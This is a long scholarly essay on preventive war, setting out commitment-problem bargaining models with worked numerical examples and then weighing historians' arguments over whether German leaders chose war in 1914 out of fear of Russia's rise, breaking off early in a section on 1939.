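| Value to the declining state | Chance of winning falls to 40% | Chance of winning falls to 70% |
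|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most it can get today in peace | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| What it will get tomorrow in peace | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Peace in total, at most | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Both states could do better than the war in the left-hand column. If the rising state conceded all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's, the declining state would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But tomorrow the rising state could demand 0.7 and get it. Both states know this today, so the declining state has no reason to believe a promise to settle for 0.4.

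Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight tomorrow rather than accept worse terms, its rival would gain no bargaining power, and it would have no reason to fight today. But by tomorrow it will prefer accepting 0.3 to fighting, and its rival knows this.

In this example, war follows if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than its current chance of losing. It has an 80 percent chance of winning today, so a fall of more than 20 percentage points leads to war. A state this strong can already claim most of today's prize, so its rival has little left to offer as compensation. The rival of an evenly matched state can offer much more, and in the two-period version no fall in that state's chances would make it fight. This supports Copeland's view that the danger comes from strong states that expect to decline.

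### How large must the shift be?

Raising the cost of war barely helps to restore peace here. If war costs each side 0.4 instead of 0.1, fighting today is worth 1.2 to the declining state. Peace is worth only 1, because tomorrow the state will be so reluctant to fight that its rival can take everything. The declining state prefers peace only if the cost exceeds 0.6. Leaders who dread war can therefore still have reason to fight now, because their rival would exploit that dread later.

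In a longer contest, an even smaller decline can cause war, because a concession in one period has to make up for worse terms in all the later ones. If ten periods follow today's instead of one, a fall of just over 2 percentage points is enough to make the stronger state fight, and just over 5 points is enough for an evenly matched one. Shifts of that size must be common, yet wars are rare, so some of the assumptions must overstate the likelihood of war.

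The main reason is probably the assumption that the rising state always makes the offers and so keeps everything the two states save by avoiding war. Powell derived a stricter condition that doesn't depend on who makes the offers. War becomes unavoidable if the amount the rising state could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two states together would save by not fighting.

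The original two-period example is exactly at this threshold. The rising state could secure 0.3 by fighting today and 0.5 by fighting tomorrow, and this increase of 0.2 equals what the two sides would save through peace. If the declining state made the offers tomorrow, it could keep 0.5, and peace would be worth 1.5, the same as war. It would then prefer peace if the cost of war were any higher than 0.1. So the war in the example results from the rising state's strong bargaining position as well as from the shift in power. If the declining state's chance of winning fell to 30 percent, there would be a war whoever made the offers.

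Powell also models an endless contest between very patient states, in which war destroys a fixed share of everything at stake. If that share is a fifth, war occurs only if the chance of winning shifts by more than 25 percentage points. If it is a half, no shift is large enough. The theory therefore best explains wars that leaders expect to be quick and to cause little destruction. It does not easily explain why anyone would choose a war they expected to ruin both sides.

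The same calculation applies to first strikes, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to attack first, which amounts to a shift in power. If we again assume that war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, no settlement between patient states is stable once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points compared with waiting for the enemy to strike.

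### A fear of the peace

In Copeland's theory, a declining state's leaders worry about survival and about what a stronger rival might one day want. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It knows exactly what the rival wants, and the rival would rather not fight either. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to pressure Washington.

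This weakens Kydd's objection that a rising state can signal peaceful intentions. In Fearon's model such a signal would not be enough, since even a state with no desire for conquest would ask for better terms once it could get them. Accepting limits on its forces could still work, but only by reducing the shift in power.

In the model, a rising state therefore has a reason to limit its own growth. In the two-period example, it could avoid war by giving up enough strength to keep the declining state's chance of winning at 60 percent. It would then get 0.5 over the two periods instead of 0.3. Fearon thinks European diplomats once did something similar. Under "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let other states make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

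The model also contradicts the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that states are unlikely to fight if they agree about their relative power. In the model, the states agree completely about their present and future power, and this agreement helps cause the war. Fearon thinks the preventive motive usually works together with hidden information, by making leaders more willing to risk a war they still hope to avoid. He doesn't conclude that most wars happen as they do in the model.

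### Slow shifts and chosen shifts

Powell stresses large and rapid shifts, but the declines Copeland studies take decades. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that a long series of small shifts can have the same effect as a single large one. Suppose that a state's chance of winning falls by 5 points a year for eight years, from 80 to 40 percent, and that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Each year's fall is far below the 25 points needed to cause war between patient states in Powell's model, but the total fall is 40 points.

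Whether the declining state fights then depends on how much its leaders care about the distant future. The most generous peace possible would let it keep the whole prize for the eight years until its decline ended. With these numbers, its leaders would still prefer war today if they discounted each later year by less than about 3.5 percent. Less patient leaders would accept the peace and leave the later losses to their successors. Krainin's result implies that a slow decline can lead to preventive war in theory, but only if the government is more patient than many seem to be.

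In the cases discussed so far, power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. But a state can also cause a shift by choosing to build a new weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this matters greatly, because a state that can see its rival's choice can deter the rival from building.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning stays at 80 percent unless its rival starts an arms programme today, which would cost the rival 0.05. If the rival does nothing, it gets 0.5 over the two periods. If it starts the programme openly, the declining state attacks at once, and the rival can expect only 0.25. So it doesn't start the programme, and there is no war.

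Secrecy spoils this, because a rival that conceals the programme until it is complete would get 0.85. The declining state knows how tempting that is, so it has reason to suspect even an innocent rival. If it thinks a secret programme is more likely than not, it will prefer war even to an offer of all of today's prize. Debs and Monteiro conclude that leaders may attack a state that isn't arming, citing the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as their example. On this account, wars over deliberate armament come from poor information as much as from the commitment problem. The pure commitment problem applies better to economic growth, since a government can hardly promise to stop its economy growing.

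### Bargains over the sources of power

Two states may also bargain over something that would make one of them stronger. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise that he wouldn't may have contributed to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

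Later work by Fearon, which Powell sets out, shows that such concessions do not end in war as long as each small piece of land brings only a small gain in strength. The stronger side then takes one piece after another, and the weaker side never loses enough at any one time to make fighting worthwhile. The weaker side may give up a great deal of territory this way without fighting.

War becomes possible when a small piece of land brings a large gain, as a mountain pass or a river crossing might. How large the gain must be depends partly on which state has the upper hand in bargaining. If the state asking for land has it, even a small gain can be enough when the states are very patient. If the other state has it, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the gain must be at least 25 points.

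### Governments with something else to lose

In their basic models, Fearon and Powell treat each state as a single person, which leaves out the domestic politics that Levy thought important. Powell also considers a state with two rival factions. Suppose the state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.48 of the prize to the country as a whole, and the enemy would concede up to 0.68 to avoid it, so both countries would do better with any settlement between those figures. But suppose the ruling faction has a 40 percent chance of staying in power after a deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory, and that whichever faction is out of power gets only a tenth of the country's share. The rulers would then need a settlement worth about 0.94 to prefer peace, far more than the enemy would concede.

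A deal at home could solve this if the opposition promised to look after the present rulers once it came to power, but that promise is no more reliable than a rising state's promise to its rival. These rulers fear losing their own power, which can happen even if their country is not declining.

The expense of deterrence can also lead to war. If two states together spend 12 percent of their combined income on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 10 percent of that income, at least one of them may prefer to fight and save the expense. Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. A leader in this position may say that time is running out, much as the leader of a declining state would, even though the balance of power is steady.

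### Risk, and wars that grow

Kim and Morrow published a different model in 1992, in which leaders' attitudes to risk play a larger part. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, derives it step by step. Time runs from −1, when the declining state is stronger, through 0, when the two are equal, to 1, when its rival is stronger. The rising state can demand better terms at any moment. If the declining state resists, they fight at the current odds, and the result of the war holds until the end. If it yields, it will have to keep yielding, on terms that get worse as its power falls.

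A risk-neutral declining state stops resisting at time 1 − √(12C/g), where C is the cost of war and g is the speed of the shift. If g is 0.6 and C is 0.05, it resists until the two states are equal. If C is 0.2 instead, it gives in from the start. A faster shift makes it resist for longer, as Levy would expect.

But a faster shift has the opposite effect on the rising state, which can expect concessions soon without fighting. Kim and Morrow find that a rising state is more willing to fight if it likes taking risks, is unhappy with the present terms, expects war to do it little harm and is growing slowly. Rapid growth therefore need not make war more likely overall. This supports Copeland's argument that a rising state should wait. The model can't be used to test the rest of his theory, however, because war occurs in it only if both sides are willing to fight, whereas his declining state can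 attack a rival that wants to avoid war.

The results for the declining state's own attitude to risk are less reliable, because they depend on the formula used for how leaders value outcomes. Under Kim and Morrow's formula, a cautious declining state generally resists for longer. Florida State University's notes use another formula that is just as reasonable, and over the ordinary range the result reverses. With the numbers above, a moderately cautious state gives in slightly after parity under Kim and Morrow's formula and slightly before it under the other.

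Kim and Morrow also doubt that power shifts cause major wars directly. Parity has no special importance in their model, since a predictable shift should have the same effect whether it takes the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength. They expect rational states to grant concessions as power shifts, so that grievances don't pile up, and they think no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody.

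In their view, power shifts cause small wars, and some of these grow when other great powers join in. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Such wars spread if the great powers' quarrels are closely linked. They then last longer than anyone planned because there are more fronts, more allies to satisfy and no strong outsider left to threaten intervention. Copeland's theory, by contrast, requires leaders who knowingly accept a major war.

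## Did Germany go to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's rise?

The First World War is the best-documented case for testing whether leaders ever knowingly choose a major war. Most historians accept that German leaders' worry about Russia's growth affected what they did in July 1914. They disagree about whether those leaders wanted a great war for that reason or only accepted the risk of one. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents several views. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks German leaders took a gamble, and that people in Paris and St Petersburg reasoned in much the same way. Copeland answers that Germany alone preferred a great war to peace. The historian Stephen Schuker also blames Germany, but thinks its fear of Russia had little basis.

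### The trend German leaders saw

Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land, by Copeland's figures. Its army had recovered slowly from defeat by Japan in 1905, but a programme adopted in 1914 was meant to enlarge it by about 40 percent, and French loans were helping to pay for railways through Russian Poland towards the German border. Russia expected to finish both in about 1917. Germany was still ahead in military power but far behind in potential power, which is the position Copeland considers most dangerous.

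Better Russian railways could ruin Germany's only war plan. France and Russia had been allies for twenty years, and the German general staff expected to fight both at once. Its Schlieffen Plan sent most of the army west through Belgium to defeat France before Russia could assemble its forces, which left the eastern border thinly defended. To take invented numbers, suppose Germany needs six weeks to defeat France and Russia needs eight to bring up its full strength, so the plan can work. If new railways cut the eight weeks to four, a full Russian army faces a thinly defended border for two weeks. Germany had no other plan to use because the general staff had dropped its alternative after 1912.

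Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the general staff, was the nephew of the general whose demands for preventive war Bismarck had blocked. *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* (Moran, 2002) reports that the younger Moltke calculated that in "two or three years" Russia's railways would be good enough to defeat Germany's war plan. He told Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign office, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but that he didn't know how he would cope with them in a few years. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, recalled in 1918 that the military had told him much the same, and admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

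Germany may have been able to do something about the trend. It spent only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg cites, thinks it could have afforded more, but that its political institutions limited spending. Schuker points out that Germany had the second-largest economy in the world. The banker Max Warburg and the shipping magnate Albert Ballin told Kaiser Wilhelm II that the country was gaining strength relative to its rivals every year and could safely wait.

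Germany's fear of Russia only partly fits Copeland's theory. Germany could not match Russia's population or land, which pointed to a deep decline. But a gap in troops and railways that would open within three years looks more like a reversible "power oscillation", which Copeland would not normally expect to cause a war. German leaders seem to have had both kinds of decline in mind and rarely separated them.

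### From Sarajevo to war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb revolutionary, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austrian leaders wanted to punish Serbia, but Russia was Serbia's patron. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and Bethmann promised to back Austria even if Russia came to Serbia's aid, which historians call the "blank cheque". Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, thought its terms would end Serbian independence. Over the next two days Russian ministers decided to stand by Serbia and began secret preparations for mobilization. Serbia neither accepted nor rejected the ultimatum outright, and Austria declared war on it on 28 July.

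Russia announced a partial mobilization, against Austria only, on 29 July. The next day it ordered a general mobilization, which also covered the German border. The news reached Berlin on the morning of 31 July. German leaders gave Russia twelve hours to stand down. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and sent troops into neutral Belgium on 4 August. Britain then entered the war.

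### Copeland's case for a deliberate war

Copeland argues that German leaders wanted a great war from late June onwards and worked to get it on the best possible terms. He thinks no other account explains why they changed their policy towards Austria and why they declared war on Russia when they did. He had already discussed both decisions in a 2014 essay on the "puzzles" of the war.

In the winter of 1912–13, during the First Balkan War, Austria and Russia kept forces mobilized on their common border for months, and Germany restrained Austria. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann wrote to the Austrian foreign minister that Russia could hardly stand by while Austria attacked Serbia, and that forcing a solution would be a grave error when conditions might improve. The same day, Moltke wrote to his Austrian counterpart that he expected a European war sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come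 from the Slavs". In July 1914, German leaders urged Austria to act against Serbia.

Copeland thinks the difference was that Germany was now ready. At a meeting the Kaiser called in December 1912, Moltke said that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months, until June 1914, to widen the Kiel Canal for the newest battleships.

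The meeting is weak evidence, although the dates fit well. Bethmann did not attend. Fritz Fischer, the German historian whose books of 1961 and 1969 blamed Germany for the war, claimed that the meeting had decided on war and that Bethmann then began preparing the public for it. Almost every historian has since dropped the first claim. Trachtenberg checked the memorandum that Fischer cited for the second and found that Bethmann had called the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" and forbidden any press campaign for them. He notes that Copeland's first book had accepted some of Fischer's claims about the episode. Bethmann's letter of February 1913 is also ambiguous, because he may have been hoping for better conditions for a war or for a diplomatic settlement.

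Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August is harder to explain away. German troops were going west and would not attack Russia for weeks, so there was no military reason to declare war immediately. The civilian leaders hid the decision from every senior officer except Moltke, and they delayed declaring war on France, the country they meant to attack first. Bethmann told his angry generals that international law required a declaration before an attack. Copeland finds this explanation absurd because Germany invaded Belgium three days later without declaring war first. He thinks Bethmann declared war on Russia early because Austria and Russia were still talking and might have settled their dispute.

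Copeland has two pieces of direct evidence for this. A German foreign office official reportedly admitted on 31 July that the government's only fear was that Russia would climb down at the last moment. This is thirdhand, since the official told a neutral diplomat, who told the British ambassador in St Petersburg, who put it in his memoirs. The second is a remark Moltke made on 1 August, after a false report that Britain would keep France neutral. The Kaiser was delighted and wanted to stop the advance in the west, but Moltke protested that this would throw the army into disarray. According to the diary of Admiral Georg von Müller, he added that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

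Copeland takes this to mean that Moltke was afraid of peace. He may well have been, though the remark also sounds like sarcasm from a general whose only plan was falling apart. Both remarks also date from after Russia's general mobilization. Bethmann had said in late July that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. The German government could therefore have hoped for a small war on 5 July and still have wanted a big one by 1 August. The declaration is good evidence of what Germany wanted at the end of the crisis, but much weaker evidence of what it wanted at the beginning.

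For the start of the crisis, Copeland relies on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary. On 6 July Riezler wrote that Russia's military power was growing fast, that its railways in Poland would make Germany's position untenable, and that Austria was weakening. He added that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, which Bethmann expected to overturn everything that existed, whoever won. "The future belongs to Russia," Riezler wrote, "which grows and grows". The entry is good evidence that Bethmann feared Russia's rise. It also counts against Fischer's argument that Germany's rulers wanted a war to calm unrest at home, as does Bethmann's remark in June that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones.

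On 8 July Riezler recorded Bethmann's view of the possible outcomes. If war came "from the East", so that Germany seemed to be fighting for Austria, there was a prospect of winning it. If war did not come, because the Tsar didn't want it or France advised peace, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting Russia and France. Copeland takes "still" as a sign that Bethmann wanted a great war and would settle for a diplomatic victory. That reading relies heavily on one word, which Bethmann might also have used if he had taken a risk and was reassuring himself that he could live with either result.

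### How did German leaders rank the outcomes?

Copeland sums up the dispute by ranking five outcomes from best to worst for German leaders. A local war here means one between Austria and Serbia alone.

| Rank | Germany according to Copeland | Germany according to Trachtenberg, as Copeland describes him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with allied support | Local war |
| 2 | Local war | Negotiated peace |
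| 3 | Negotiated peace | Status quo |
| 4 | Status quo | Continental war with allied support |
| 5 | Continental war without allied support | Continental war without allied support |

Much of what Germany did in July fits both rankings. Under either, we would expect its leaders to encourage Austria, refuse early compromises and try to blame Russia. The main difference is that if Russia had backed down, German leaders would have been disappointed under Copeland's ranking but delighted under the other.

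A ranking between these two is also plausible, with a local war first, a continental war second and the status quo well below both. Suppose, for illustration, that German leaders value a local war at 1, the status quo at 0.5 and a continental war at 0. They will support Austria if they think the risk of a continental war is below 50 percent. If fear of Russia's growth lowers the value of the status quo to 0.2, they will accept a risk of up to 80 percent, even though they still regard a continental war as the worst result. If they also value a continental war now at 0.3, because they think they have a fair chance of winning it, they will support Austria whatever the risk. In the last two cases, fear of decline makes war more likely, even though a local war remains their first choice.

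### A gamble on a local war?

Trachtenberg cites good evidence that German leaders at first hoped for a local war. A diary entry about their discussion on 5 July records the general view that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. Even John Röhl, who thinks they decided on a European war that week, accepts that the Kaiser, the chancellor and the army leaders all took this view. Christopher Clark, whose book *The Sleepwalkers* spread responsibility for the war among several governments, also thinks they believed the war could be kept local. Thomas Otte goes further, saying that Bethmann gave no thought to preventive war, but this is hard to reconcile with what Bethmann said later.

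Copeland can point out that in 1913 Bethmann called it "almost impossible" for Russia to stand aside. Trachtenberg replies that Bethmann was trying to restrain Austria at the time and had good reason to stress the danger. Moran takes a position between them. He calls it absurd to say that Germany willed a world war, but thinks its leaders forced a confrontation that could have stayed local only if Russia made large concessions, which nobody in Berlin seriously expected.

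Historians disagree about a letter that Jagow sent on 18 July to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London. Fischer paraphrased it as an argument that the struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that this was the best moment for it. Trachtenberg found no such struggle in the letter. Jagow wrote that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years, and would therefore want to avoid war now, so the conflict might stay local. But Schuker, who defends Fischer's reading, quotes the ending, where Jagow says he does not wish for a preventive war but "if the opportunity offers itself, we must not recoil". This is close to the middle ranking, since Jagow hoped for a local war and was prepared to accept a larger one.

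Trachtenberg also objects to treating Germany's late interest in compromise as proof that it wanted war. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, described crises as competitions in risk-taking, in which the danger of war makes each side give way. A government that offers terms early gives up its leverage, so even a government that hopes to win without fighting will hold out until the last moment. Trachtenberg thinks both sides behaved this way in July, and he is astonished by how little thought anyone gave to what a settlement might look like.

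The moods that witnesses recorded at the end of the crisis are mixed evidence. A Bavarian officer saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the Berlin war ministry when Russia mobilized, and Müller wrote that the government had managed brilliantly to make Germany appear the victim. But Bethmann told Prussian ministers on 30 July that control had been lost and the stone had started rolling, and Moltke broke down in tears that night as he predicted a world war. Schuker trusts the officer's and Müller's diaries more, because he thinks Bethmann meant his words to get back to the Social Democrats. This is a fair point about Bethmann, but it doesn't explain Moltke's tears, and the cheerful officers did not make the decision to go to war.

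The generals' haste in the last week may also have had a more immediate cause than Russia's long-term rise. German intelligence was detecting Russia's secret preparations, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's position was getting worse from day to day. He feared what would happen in the next fortnight, and would have done so even if Russia had planned no new railways. This fear is closer to the motive for a preemptive attack than to the worry about 1917. The two are easy to confuse because both led Moltke to demand action.

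### Did France and Russia think the same way?

Trachtenberg argues that a preventive motive can't make Germany mainly responsible for the war if its rivals had one too. In early 1913 General Edouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, reportedly favoured "a war now". On 30 July 1914 he wrote that France would never find a better strategic occasion, and a Russian attaché saw "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff. On 6 August Raymond Poincaré, the French president, thought the worst possible outcome was Germany accepting American mediation, because mediation would leave Germany as strong as ever. In Russia, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, said in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that beginning it soon would be advantageous.

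Most of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Schuker says that Castelnau had no influence on policy, and that the historian who collected the French evidence found no responsible official proposing to use the Balkans as an excuse for preventive war. Poincaré made his remark three days after Germany declared war on France. Sukhomlinov talked boldly in official meetings in July 1914 but let Sazonov know through private channels how weak the army was.

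Copeland adds that France and Russia had good reason to prefer a later war, since Russia would be much stronger by 1917. In his view, French leaders wanted peace, but once they believed that Germany was going to attack, they wanted to fight alongside Russia rather than alone. They pulled their troops back ten kilometres from the border to show Britain that they were not the aggressors. Copeland therefore argues that they were not thinking preventively, because a preventive attacker chooses war when it could have peace, and the French thought peace was no longer available.

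This distinction is useful, but it causes a problem for Copeland, because Moltke also said that war was inevitable. Levy says such a belief strengthens the preventive motive. If it disqualifies the French, it should also disqualify Moltke, Copeland's best German witness. The French and Moltke really differed in their grounds for the belief. In late July French leaders expected a German attack within days and were right, while Moltke had been predicting a war with Russia for years, and nobody was about to attack Germany.

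### Who in Berlin had the preventive motive?

Scholars disagree about how many people in a government must fear decline before a war counts as preventive. Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, notes that some scholars call a war preventive if anyone in the attacking government had this fear. Vasquez himself requires fear of decline to be the primary cause of the war and any other causes to be clearly secondary. He applies these criteria to individual German leaders, and names Copeland as the clearest exponent of the preventive explanation.

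Moltke comes closest to meeting this standard. He had argued for an early war since 1912, always on the ground that Germany's position would worsen with time. But he had not succeeded, and the final decision rested with the Kaiser and the chancellor. When the Kaiser ordered him on 1 August to halt the western advance, he had to comply.

Fear of Russia's rise explains the Kaiser's behaviour much less well. He wrote "Now or never!" on a dispatch in which his ambassador in Vienna reported urging caution, and Moran treats this as the sign that German policy had changed. But in the same note the Kaiser went on to demand that Austria deal with the Serbs, and Trachtenberg objects that Fischer wrongly took the note to be about a European war. On 30 July the Kaiser complained that a net had fallen over Germany's head. Two days later he was overjoyed to hear that France might stay out. He seems to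 have wanted Austria to crush Serbia, and there is little sign that he was thinking about Russia's future power when he gave Austria the blank cheque.

Bethmann is the crucial case. He shared Moltke's forecast and later admitted its influence, yet he had resisted pressure for war in 1913 and dreaded what a European war would bring. Fear of Russia probably explains why he was willing to risk war in 1914, but he also wanted to rescue Austria's position as a great power and split his opponents. Under Vasquez's rule, these other aims make it hard to call the war preventive unless they too came from the fear of decline. To some extent they did, since a weaker Austria and a solid Franco-Russian alliance were both part of the future he feared.

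Vasquez also looks to Austria-Hungary for an alternative explanation. Austria made the first attack of the war, on Serbia, and it was a declining state with no military lead over the other great powers. Copeland's theory does not predict that such a state would begin a major war, and he accepts that Austria wanted only a small one.

### Was the threat real?

Schuker accepts that German leaders feared Russia but thinks they had no good reason to. They had no intelligence suggesting that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. The two countries' trade was growing, and Russia had agreed to the German railway from Berlin to Baghdad. Lichnowsky told Jagow that the general staff had been talking about preventive war since Bismarck's day and that Russia had never attacked. Schuker traces the fear to a belief, common among educated Germans, that Teutons and Slavs were bound to fight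 for supremacy. He refuses to call a war preventive when the danger is vague, hypothetical and at some indefinite point in the future.

Copeland's assumptions give him an answer. Jagow conceded in his letter that the Russian government of the day was peace-loving and fairly friendly to Germany. He was worried that governments change, and that a later one would have a much bigger army. This is almost exactly the uncertainty about future intentions on which Copeland built his theory. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who introduced the exchange, also thinks the fear was not unreasonable, although he suggests that Germany's own earlier conduct may have helped to surround it with enemies. (Its naval race with Britain is the usual example.)

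Schuker's objection still matters, because Copeland holds culture and ideology constant. If leaders with different ideas about race and struggle would not have been alarmed by Russia's railways, then the balance of power explains only part of the decision. Moltke and the Kaiser both talked about a racial war, so such ideas probably made some difference. But Moltke's estimate of how the railways would affect his war plan did not depend on those ideas.

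Moran thinks Germany stood to lose the ability to carry out a bold offensive on two fronts, and would have had to adopt a more defensive strategy. That would have been a real decline in power, but far from a threat to its survival. The next four years of fighting showed that the weapons of the time gave defenders the advantage, so Germany might have been quite safe on the defensive. But its generals, like most in Europe, believed that attackers had the advantage.

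### Why didn't Russia wait?

If declining states have reason to fight early, rising ones should try hard to put war off. In a 2017 article, Levy and the historian William Mulligan examined how the target of a preventive war responds. Russia's ministers knew that it needed to delay war for about three more years, yet they chose a course that made war likely in 1914.

Russia's leaders had earlier been more careful. Pyotr Stolypin, the leading minister until his assassination in 1911, had thought Russia far too weak for an aggressive foreign policy, as did his successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, whom the Tsar dismissed in early 1914. Russia had given way when Austria annexed Bosnia in 1908–09 and again over the borders of Albania in 1912. By Schuker's account, Sazonov told the other ministers on 24 July that if Russia backed down once more, others would treat it as a decadent state and challenge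 it again. The agriculture minister said that nobody wanted war but that concessions would not guarantee peace. The war and navy ministers privately expected Russia to be weaker than Germany and Austria until 1917 or 1918, but feared that saying so in public would seem cowardly.

Russia's ministers agreed to advise Serbia to accept whatever it could without losing its independence, and to ask Austria for more time. On 27 July Sazonov talked of building "a golden bridge" for Austria to retreat across. But they would not abandon Serbia altogether, and the argument that Russia should simply have waited leaves out their reasons.

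Waiting had disadvantages for Russia. Serbia's independence and Russia's standing in the Balkans were sources of power, so Russia would have lost some of the strength it was waiting for if it had conceded them. Another retreat might also have damaged the alliance with France. Poincaré was upset to hear that Russia would advise the Serbs not to resist an invasion, and suspected that the Russians were trying to evade their responsibilities. The government also faced pressure at home. Much of the press and the educated elite sympathized with the Serbs, and Sazonov worried about public order if the government gave in.

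Most importantly, a rising power benefits from waiting only if its rival does not attack first. Sazonov told the Tsar that Austria and Germany would not have framed the ultimatum as they did unless they wanted a general war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Russia assigns a value of 0.7 to conceding and being left to grow, 0.35 to fighting now, and 0.2 to conceding and being attacked by Germany anyway. If a firm stand is certain to bring war, Russia should concede unless it puts the chance of a later attack above 70 percent. But if a firm stand has a one-in-three chance of making Austria and Germany back down, an outcome worth 0.8 to Russia, the threshold falls to 40 percent, so Russian leaders did not need to be sure that Germany wanted war in order to stand firm.

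A declining state's motive for preventive war can thus remove its rival's reason to wait. Fear of a German attack also affected how Russia prepared. Because Russia mobilized slowly, it had to begin early, and it tried to do so in secret. A Russian military document of 1912 had recommended lulling the enemy's fears with clever diplomacy. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day France urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. These early measures were sensible for a state expecting an attack, but Trachtenberg thinks they greatly raised the risk of war, because Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly and German intelligence was likely to find out about them.

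Copeland's simpler explanation is that Russia and France acted as they did because Germany had made war inevitable. But this does not fit well with the rest of his argument. By his own ranking, German leaders preferred the status quo to fighting without Austria, and he thinks they needed Russia to mobilize first so that Austria would fight and the German public would support the war. If that is right, Russia could have prevented war in July by giving in completely. Russia would have lost a great deal, and Germany might have found another occasion for war, but Russia would have gained time, which it needed most. Russian leaders could not know this, however, and Sazonov didn't even learn of the blank cheque until later.

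### What the theories explain

For Organski's theory to explain the war, German leaders must have resented a world order led by Britain. Trachtenberg finds no direct evidence that they were seeking world power in July 1914. He notes that by then Russia had replaced Britain as the main enemy and the army had regained priority over the navy. German leaders also hoped that Britain would stay out, which would be strange if they were fighting to replace it. Schuker gives more weight to Germany's demand for a larger share of world power, dating from 1897, and to the huge annexations it sought during the war. But governments often expand their aims once a war begins, and leaders who feared Russia would have wanted land in the east anyway.

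Waltz's account of allies dragging one another into war partly fits, because Jagow thought Germany had to support Austria before Austria became too weak to be useful. But the same alliances were in place when Germany restrained Austria in the winter of 1912–13, so they cannot explain why German policy changed. A forecast of how strong Russia would be in 1917 might explain the change.

The bargaining models cannot easily explain why German leaders risked a war they expected to be so destructive. Moltke wrote on 28 July that the war would wreck the civilization of almost all Europe for decades, and he had doubted since 1905 that Germany could beat even France quickly. Patient states in Powell's model would never choose a war that destructive. German leaders may have cared far more about their country's rank than about the destruction, or they may not have fully believed their own predictions.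 Some certainly hoped that Russia would stay out and that such a war would therefore not happen.

Copeland explains convincingly why Russia, not Britain, preoccupied German leaders, and why they were more ready for war in 1914 than they expected to be in 1917. His claim that they wanted a continental war from the start is less convincing, because the evidence from early July fits better with leaders who hoped for a local war and thought that, if a larger one came, it had better come soon. Levy's more modest claim is compatible with this evidence: fear of decline made German leaders accept a risk they had refused a year and a half earlier, but that risk became a major war only because Austria decided to attack Serbia and Russia refused to give way again.

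## Was the German attack of 1939 a preventive war?

In his chapter *The Rise of Russia and the Outbreak of World War II*, Copeland argues that fear of Russia drove Germany to war again in 1939. In his view, German leaders believed they had to defeat the Soviet Union while they still had the stronger army. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later. Germany defeated France in 1940 and attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. Historians disagree about whether German leaders wanted a major war in 1914, but few doubt that Adolf Hitler wanted conquest, so the dispute about 1939 is over how much fear of decline contributed to the war.

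### Fear of Soviet growth

In the late 1930s Germany was again strong in military power and weak in potential power. It had about 80 million people after its annexations of 1938, while the Soviet Union had about 170 million and far more land and raw materials. The Soviet Union was also industrializing fast under Stalin's Five-Year Plans, which began in 1928. Maiolo (2021) explains in *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War* that the plans aimed to catch up with the capitalist economies, partly to prepare for a war with them that Soviet officials thought inevitable. German leaders therefore had at least as much reason to worry about Russia's long-term growth as their predecessors had in 1914.

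Hitler described this worry in a memorandum of August 1936, which launched a Four-Year Plan for the German economy. He wrote that the Red Army was growing stronger every year and asked his readers to imagine it in ten, fifteen or twenty years. A Soviet victory, he warned, would mean the annihilation of the German people. He ordered the army to be ready to fight, and the economy to be ready for war, within four years. This is the best document for Copeland's case, and it closely resembles what Riezler wrote about Russia in July 1914.

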